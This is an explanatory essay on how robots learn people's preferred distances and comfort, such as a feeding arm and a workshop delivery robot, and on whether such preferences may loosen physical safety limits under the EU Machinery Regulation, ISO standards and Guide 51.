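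The main example is a robot arm that feeds people who need help eating. The robot chooses where to put the plate, how to position its arm, which sauce to use and how the person should signal that they are ready for a bite. It asks people whether the arm is blocking their view and learns how much obstruction each person will accept. Because it learns a threshold instead of memorising one good position, it can apply the same preference when someone moves the plate or adds a drink.

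The robot has to try unfamiliar options to learn, so it considers the plans that meet the fixed safety constraints and picks the ones whose acceptability is most uncertain. In one simulation, a robot handed books to someone in bed. A version that only repeated what had worked settled on the first acceptable book and handover position, and never learned the person's other preferences or full range of motion.

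Sixty people tested the method on a website with five imaginary meals. They compared its choices with those of a system that had general knowledge about food but learned nothing about the participants. From the second meal on, they significantly preferred the personalised choices. One person then had a fifth meal with a real robot, which moved the plate, and later the drink, to keep the person's view clear.

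These results support learning preferences within fixed constraints, but the preferences were about sauces, signals, conversation and blocked views, not about how dangerous a movement seemed. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as safe as the constraints engineers give it. They also note that some preferences, such as wanting the robot to be as fast as safety allows, are better expressed as cost functions than as constraints.

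Personal constraints can leave the robot with no plan. If the woman wants the robot to stay 2 m away and the only aisle passes within 1.5 m of her bench, the robot has to wait, ask her or call someone. Silver and colleagues' method provides a fallback for such cases, though they never needed it in their experiments.

### Feedback in words

If the woman pushes the robot away, the robot can't tell whether it was too close, too fast or too noisy, but she can specify the problem in words. If she says "too fast", the robot should lower its gain and keep the boundary where it is. If she says "too close", it should move the boundary outwards.

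Silver and colleagues' robot learns some preferences from answers in ordinary language. It asks which sauce someone would like with the food in front of them, and a language model turns the answers into a short summary of their tastes. The robot uses this summary to choose a sauce for a new dish. The website study didn't test spoken answers, which people would have to give over the noise of a workshop or while eating. A misheard "no closer" could do more harm than the wrong sauce, so the robot should repeat a spoken limit back before changing anything.

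### Where learning fails

When there are only a few answers, one mistake can have a large effect. In the comparison example, a wrong answer changes the probabilities, but later answers can correct them. Xie and colleagues' method permanently discards limits that conflict with a correction, even if the correction was a mistake. They suggest tolerating small inconsistencies or screening out likely mistakes, but haven't tested either. The people pushing the real arm were new to robots, and Xie and colleagues think caution made some of their corrections ineffective, so people who are afraid to touch a robot may be worse at teaching it to keep away.

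A robot has no feedback from someone it has just met. In the feeding study, personalisation made no clear difference at the first meal. A poor choice of sauce is easily corrected, but a visitor who crosses the workshop once may leave before the robot learns anything. The robot therefore needs a default for her, such as the lower gain. Data from earlier users could help set that default, but those users chose to work with the robot and may be more relaxed about it than she is.

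Learning can be dangerous if the robot has to approach a limit to find it. In Xie and colleagues' games, the robots started with constraints that let them hit the gate or the slot, which was harmless in a simulation. For the real arm, the researchers sealed the watering pot until people were satisfied with its movement. A workshop robot's collisions can't be made harmless in the same way, so it should explore only distances and speeds that its fixed limits already allow. Even then, it could frighten the woman.

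Preferences also change, as they did in Koay and colleagues' five-week study. If the woman's preferred distance fell from 2 m to 1.2 m, a robot that had discarded everything below 1.5 m would have to start learning again to discover the change. Relabelling old examples, as Prabhakar and Billard propose, would let her change her mind in either direction, provided that someone asked her to relabel them.

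A robot can also wrongly conclude that a person accepts its behaviour because they haven't stopped it. Xie and colleagues' method assumes that the person considers all movement before an emergency stop safe, but Zhou and colleagues' study of wearable arms showed that people don't always stop a robot that bothers them.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the woman dislikes its passes and that she doesn't mind them. If she complains about 30% of the passes she dislikes, five silent passes reduce the probability that she dislikes them from 50% to about 14%. If she never complains at work, the probability should stay at 50%. The robot can't tell from her silence whether she is someone who would complain. It could therefore treat a single push as enough reason to keep further away, but come closer only after she clearly agrees to it.

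## Which limits a user's preference may change

Once a robot has learned how close someone will let it come, its designers have to decide whether it may act on that preference. The robot seldom hurts anyone by giving a person more room than the physical limit requires. Letting it come closer than that limit is harder to justify, because the person may have misjudged the danger or may be standing next to someone who never agreed to the risk.

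### Three positions

The most cautious position is that preferences may only tighten the physical limits. The woman in the workshop could ask the robot to stay 1.5 m away when it needs 0.87 m to stop, but a colleague could not ask it to pass him at 0.6 m without slowing down. A preference shows how someone feels about a robot, which is poor evidence of whether its brakes and sensors will work. The students who grew confident after half an hour beside a robot arm had never seen it fail. Leaving too little room may also break someone's bone, whereas leaving too much delays the robot by a few seconds. And an inspector can test one fixed minimum much more easily than a minimum that depends on which person the robot identifies.

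But the fixed minimum of 0.87 m also depends on a judgement about people, that someone might walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. For a patient who can manage only 0.4 m/s, the same formula gives 0.39 m, so a robot that always stays 0.87 m away may withhold help without making him much safer. This is a reason to calculate his limit from his own walking speed, allowing for a stumble, rather than to let him waive it.

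A more permissive position lets an informed adult accept extra risk to himself, as people do when they choose an operation or a dangerous sport. A robot's user may have as much to gain. *Co-Robots as Care Robots* (2020) points out that care robots may touch patients or hand them things, so keeping away would defeat their purpose. But working close to people needn't add risk, because a robot can limit its force instead of keeping its distance. Lio, the care robot the paper discusses, complied with the standards for personal care and collaborative robots and caused no safety problems in practical tests.

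Rehabilitation is a better case for accepting risk. Suppose a robot supports a man who is relearning to walk. With firm support, he needs 40 sessions and has a one-in-1,000 chance of falling in each. With looser support, he does more of the work himself and needs 30 sessions, but his chance of falling in each is one in 200. His overall chance of falling rises from about 4% to 14%. A safety engineer who calculates these figures still can't tell him whether recovering ten sessions sooner is worth the added risk.

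A user's consent should count only if he knows the risk figures, can refuse without losing his treatment, can change his mind during a session and is the only person at risk. A new robot may not have a long enough record to provide them. Warnings can't make up for a poor design. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is a guide for people who write safety standards, and it rules out using information as a substitute for safe design.

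Designers could instead treat discomfort as part of product quality, like the noise of a dishwasher. This keeps the word "safe" for protection from injury, so a manufacturer can't use a friendly voice to make up for weak brakes. Certifiers also wouldn't have to pass or fail a robot on one person's ratings, which can vary a good deal from day to day. Guide 51 gives this position some support by directing standard-writers to distinguish the roles of quality and safety, and to avoid the word "safe" where readers might take it as a promise that there is no risk. Researchers often separate the two as well. Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, discusses perceived safety under ethics and society, not under physical safety.

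The weakness of this position is that some discomfort does cause harm, through flinches or long-term stress, although mild irritation at a whining motor probably doesn't.

### One robot and three people

Suppose the workshop robot delivers parts at 0.5 m/s, which requires a separation distance of 0.87 m. A technician, the woman and a visitor sit at the same bench. The technician is content for the robot to pass at 0.6 m, the woman wants 1.5 m, and the visitor, who has no use for the parts, wants 1.2 m. The robot can take a narrow aisle that passes 0.6 m from them (20 seconds at full speed), a wide aisle that passes at 1.3 m (30 seconds), or a loop around the outside of the workshop that stays more than 2 m away (60 seconds).

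The robot can use the narrow aisle without breaking the physical limit if it slows down. At 0.29 m/s, the workshop robot needs just under 0.6 m. Slowing down for the 3 m beside the bench adds about four seconds to the trip.

Let $d_i$ be the distance at which the robot passes person $i$, $p_i$ the distance that person wants, and $S$ the separation the robot needs at its current speed. If preferences may only tighten the limit, the robot must satisfy

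$$d_i \ge \max(S,\ p_i)$$

for everyone present. If informed users may accept more risk, the condition for a user who has consented becomes $d_i \ge p_i$, and everyone else keeps the stricter one. If discomfort is a matter of quality, the robot must keep $d_i \ge S$ for everyone and then choose the route with the lowest value of

$$t + w\sum_i \max(0,\ p_i - d_i),$$

where $t$ is the travel time and $w$ is the number of seconds the engineers would spend to avoid passing someone a metre closer than they want. The table uses a $w$ of 50.

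| At the bench | Preferences only tighten limits | Informed users may accept more risk | Discomfort is a matter of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | Narrow aisle, slowing down: 24 s | Narrow aisle, full speed: 20 s | Narrow aisle, slowing down: 24 s |
| Woman | Loop: 60 s | Loop: 60 s | Wide aisle: 30 s |
| Visitor | Wide aisle: 30 s | Wide aisle: 30 s | Wide aisle: 30 s |
| All three | Loop: 60 s | Loop: 60 s | Wide aisle: 30 s |

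Letting the technician accept more risk saves four seconds per delivery, or less than three minutes over 40 deliveries a day, and only when he is alone. It also means that if he walked straight at the robot as it passed, the robot could still be moving at about 0.26 m/s when he reached it. After an accident, few factories would want to defend having accepted that risk to save so little time.

The woman's preference makes much more difference. Taking the loop instead of the wide aisle adds 20 minutes over 40 deliveries, and the wide aisle falls only 20 cm short of her preferred distance of 1.5 m. The loop may be worth the extra time if she is frightened at 1.3 m, but probably isn't if she picked 1.5 m because it was a round number, so someone should ask her why she chose it. Under the quality rule, the robot would take the loop only if the engineers valued each metre of shortfall at more than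 150 seconds.

She can also affect other people's access to the robot. If somebody locks a door on the loop, a robot that treats her 1.5 m as a constraint can't get past the bench while she is there, and the technician may have to wait for parts because of a preference he doesn't share. Averaging everyone's preferences would not solve this. The average here is 1.1 m, which is closer than either the woman or the visitor wants. For two such technicians and one visitor, the average would be 0.8 m, which is below the physical limit at full speed.

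### What the rules require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), comes closest to regulating how people feel around robots. It is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Point 1.1.6 of Annex III requires designers to eliminate operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, including psychological stress, or reduce them to "the minimum possible". Designers must leave people enough space to move and avoid making them work at a pace the machine sets. Where relevant, a machine whose behaviour evolves by itself must communicate what it is going to do and why. Point 1.1.6 contains no scale or threshold for stress.

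Point 1.3.7 requires designers to adapt the prevention of dangerous contact and psychological stress to the way people and machines share a space, whether or not they work together. CEN-CENELEC's *Main changes between Annex I of machinery directive 2006/42/CE and Annex III* (2023), a list prepared by a forum of the European standards bodies, identifies this requirement as new. The requirement may matter most to bystanders, because point 1.1.6 protects "operators", meaning people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The visitor is not an operator, and the woman may not be one either if the robot only drives past her. Point 1.3.7 doesn't limit its protection against stress to operators, so it may cover both of them, but it gives no number either.

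Both points are among the regulation's essential health and safety requirements, so a manufacturer in Europe can't treat an operator's stress as only a quality issue.

The regulation also leaves little room for a user to accept extra risk. Under point 1.2.1, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The technician therefore couldn't teach the robot to pass him at 0.6 m at full speed.

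Point 1.2.5 allows some machines to run with a protective device switched off for certain operations. The machine must then be in a special mode in which hazardous functions work only while someone holds a control, and only in conditions that reduce the risk. The manufacturer may also restrict some functions to certain categories of operator. A trained technician could therefore be allowed to work closer to a machine than other people, but only in a way the manufacturer had made safe enough, regardless of how much risk the technician would accept.

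The regulation excludes motor vehicles, many household appliances and some aircraft, so whether it applies to a home robot or a drone depends on the product.

Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", which is easy to confuse with one person's risk tolerance. Standard-writers may also consider cost, suitability for the purpose and technical feasibility, but the guide does not list an individual user's willingness to take a risk. Because the definition depends on context, a society might still tolerate more risk in rehabilitation than in parts delivery, but it would be making that choice for patients in general.

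The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets limits on physical quantities when people work collaboratively with industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) lists these quantities as force, pressure and speed. The Robot Report's list of the main changes in the edition includes cybersecurity and new classes of robot but nothing on perceived safety. A limit on how workers feel would have been a big enough change to list, so its absence suggests that the standard has none. Nothing on the list suggests that a worker's tolerance can loosen a limit, either.

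ISO 13482 covers robots that serve people outside industry. In mid-2026, ISO listed its second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. The draft covers service robots for personal and commercial use, and bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. It is not intended for medical applications, and ISO (2014) excluded medical devices from the first edition too, so neither edition sets how much risk the man relearning to walk may accept. ISO warned in 2014 that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on how hard a collision could be before it caused pain or injury, and a limit for fear would have had even less evidence behind it.

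*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that the 2014 edition lists hazards such as incorrect autonomous decisions and people's lack of awareness of a robot, but no ethical hazards. The British standard BS 8611 gives designers guidance on assessing ethical risks. It could help a manufacturer consider the woman's objection, but because it is guidance, it would not give an inspector a minimum distance that the robot must keep.

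### The relation between person and robot

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises the revision of ISO 13482 in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that safety depends on how a person and a robot affect each other. In a hallway, for example, a robot might slow down because an old man hesitates, and he might then hesitate longer because the robot slowed down. If he steps back and trips, a test of the robot's speed and braking would not have revealed the problem.

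Lee accepts that the standard and related guidance cover some hazards that involve no contact, including unpredictability. But he objects that they contain no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise between people and robots, and no means of enforcement. He also asks whose gait should set the baseline and whose idea of acceptable risk should go into a standard. He says that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard.

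The formula for separation distance depends on how fast a person moves, with a baseline of 1.6 m/s. For the same robot, a child running at 3 m/s would need 1.43 m of separation and a slow-walking patient would need 0.39 m, so a committee that chooses one figure for everyone also decides whom to protect fully and whom to inconvenience.

Lee's criticism is harder to turn into a rule. An inspector can measure a robot's stopping time with no one else in the room, but testing how a robot and a person affect each other requires real or simulated people, and the result depends on which people the testers choose. One workable test would run the robot with simulated people who move at different speeds and respond to it by freezing, stepping back or coming closer. The robot would have to stay within its physical limits with all of them. This test could expose the problem in the hallway, but it would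 not measure whether the old man felt safe.

### Children and people who cannot easily object

A small child may want to hug a robot, so her preferred distance would be zero. Under Guide 51, standard-writers should consider vulnerable consumers, including people at greater risk because of their age or their physical or mental condition. These people often can't understand a hazard, so if one of them seems happy with a robot that comes too close, that is no reason to relax a physical limit.

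A parent or guardian could reasonably accept some risk on a child's behalf when the child benefits, as parents do with medical treatment. Letting a robot pass closer to the child so that the laundry arrives sooner is different, because the child bears the risk for the household's benefit. A parent or guardian should always be able to ask the robot to keep farther away.

People with dementia may object by pulling back or turning away, without speaking or pressing a button. A care robot could treat these movements as a request for more room, but if it withdrew every time, it might never feed or wash someone who is often confused. In those cases, a carer who knows the person should decide whether to continue, and the robot's force limits should apply whatever the carer decides.

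The robot also has to detect when a child is present. ZDNet Korea's *애질리티로보틱스 "휴머노이드, 집보다 공장이 먼저"* (2026) reports a talk by a safety engineer at Agility Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots. He said humanoids should start in factories, where employers can control access and train workers, because a home may contain a baby or a pet. A home robot that relaxed its limits whenever it recognised a consenting adult would depend on its sensors to detect a toddler behind the sofa, so it would be safer for the robot to assume that a child might be present.

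### Workers under pressure

An employee may agree to a closer robot because she wants to keep her job. Fant-Male and Pieters warn that an employer could press workers to consent to sharing personal data when personalised robots are expected to increase efficiency. Workers could face the same pressure over distance. If a manager sees that the employee's preference slows work by 20 minutes a day, the employee may say she is comfortable at 1.3 m even if she isn't.

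Under a rule that preferences may only tighten the limits, nobody can press a worker to accept less than the physical limit, but her manager can still press her to give up any extra distance. Employers could reduce this pressure by letting workers set their distance privately and by reporting delivery times for the whole workshop instead of for each person. The robot's schedule should also have enough slack that one worker's preference doesn't delay everyone else.

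The default matters because many newcomers won't change it. Fant-Male and Pieters describe a study in which experienced workers were happy to tune a robot's speed and distance themselves, while novices preferred the system to choose. Someone who lets the system choose hasn't given informed consent to extra risk.

Consent may not protect the employer either. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 로봇이 산업현장서 사고친다면?* (2026), a specialist at a Korean law firm explains that Korean rules generally require fences around industrial robots unless the robots meet recognised standards. After a fatal accident, investigators may ask whether managers removed foreseeable dangers, and a manager can go to prison. A worker's signed statement that he was content at 0.6 m from the robot would be a weak defence, because it would also show that the manager knew how close the robot came.

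### When one person's preference endangers another

Giving one person more room can bring a robot too close to another. Suppose the visitor moves to the opposite side of an aisle from the woman, so that the gaps on the robot's two sides add up to 2.2 m. If the robot keeps 1.5 m from her, it passes him at 0.7 m, which is too close at 0.5 m/s. Guide 51 warns against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one. The robot should satisfy the physical limit for both people before it adjusts for either person's preference.

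Their preferences still conflict after that, because together they want 2.7 m. If the robot divided the shortfall equally, it would pass the woman at 1.25 m and the visitor at 0.95 m. But the visitor gets nothing from the delivery and may not have chosen to be near a robot, which is a reason to give him his full 1.2 m and leave her 1 m. However, he will be gone in ten minutes, and she spends every working day there. If the robot is delivering the parts to her, his claim is probably stronger during a short visit. If the parts are for someone else, neither of them benefits, and her repeated exposure is a good reason to favour her.

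Preferences that don't change a distance can also create risks. A user might switch off a robot's warning sound because they dislike it, although a blind visitor relies on it. Another might ask a robot to hurry through a shared corridor. In both cases the user benefits while someone else bears much of the risk, so the user's consent is not enough.

### Stored profiles

A robot that adapts to people has to store data about them. Even a list of preferred distances could suggest which workers are anxious or have trouble moving, and heart rate recordings would reveal more. Fant-Male and Pieters report that manufacturing workers want access to their own data and want it strictly protected. They also warn that systems which allocate work by age, sex or weight could profile workers on protected characteristics, even when the designers meant to help.

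European law already limits some of the measurements. According to Fant-Male and Pieters, the EU's AI Act prohibits systems from inferring emotions from biometric data in the workplace, but does not count physical states such as fatigue and pain as emotions. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, so whether a wristband that detects fear of a robot is legal may depend on why the employer uses it. Asking the woman what distance she wants avoids most of this difficulty.

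Records kept for safety can conflict with her interest in privacy. The European Union's regulation requires software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. If those decisions used her preferred distance, it might remain in the log after she had asked her employer to delete it. Engineers could avoid this by using her preference only in the route-planning software and basing the safety system on the physical limit alone. A badge that transmitted "1.5 m" without her name would also let the robot keep that distance without storing a profile of her.

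### More comfort without less risk

Suppose a manufacturer gives the workshop robot a new voice and a rounded face, and the woman therefore lets it pass at 0.9 m instead of 1.5 m. The shorter distance is acceptable while everything works. But if the sensors developed the 0.4-second delay described earlier, the robot would need about 1.5 m, so the friendlier design has removed the extra distance that would have protected her from that fault.

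If a rule treats comfort purely as quality, a manufacturer might add a friendly face to a robot without any safety review. The Machinery Regulation requires risk assessments to cover misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". If tests show that people come closer to a friendlier robot, the manufacturer can predict that behaviour and should check the robot's faults at the shorter distance.

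An IEEE study group on humanoids has recommended matching a robot's appearance to its abilities. Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots* explains that false expectations can lead to unsafe situations or to people rejecting the technology. The group also proposed guidelines on user training and on robot behaviour that people can interpret, according to The Robot Report. These proposals would be easier to enforce if manufacturers had to publish, for every feature they advertise as reassuring, how much closer people come because of it and whether the robot can still stop in time at that distance.
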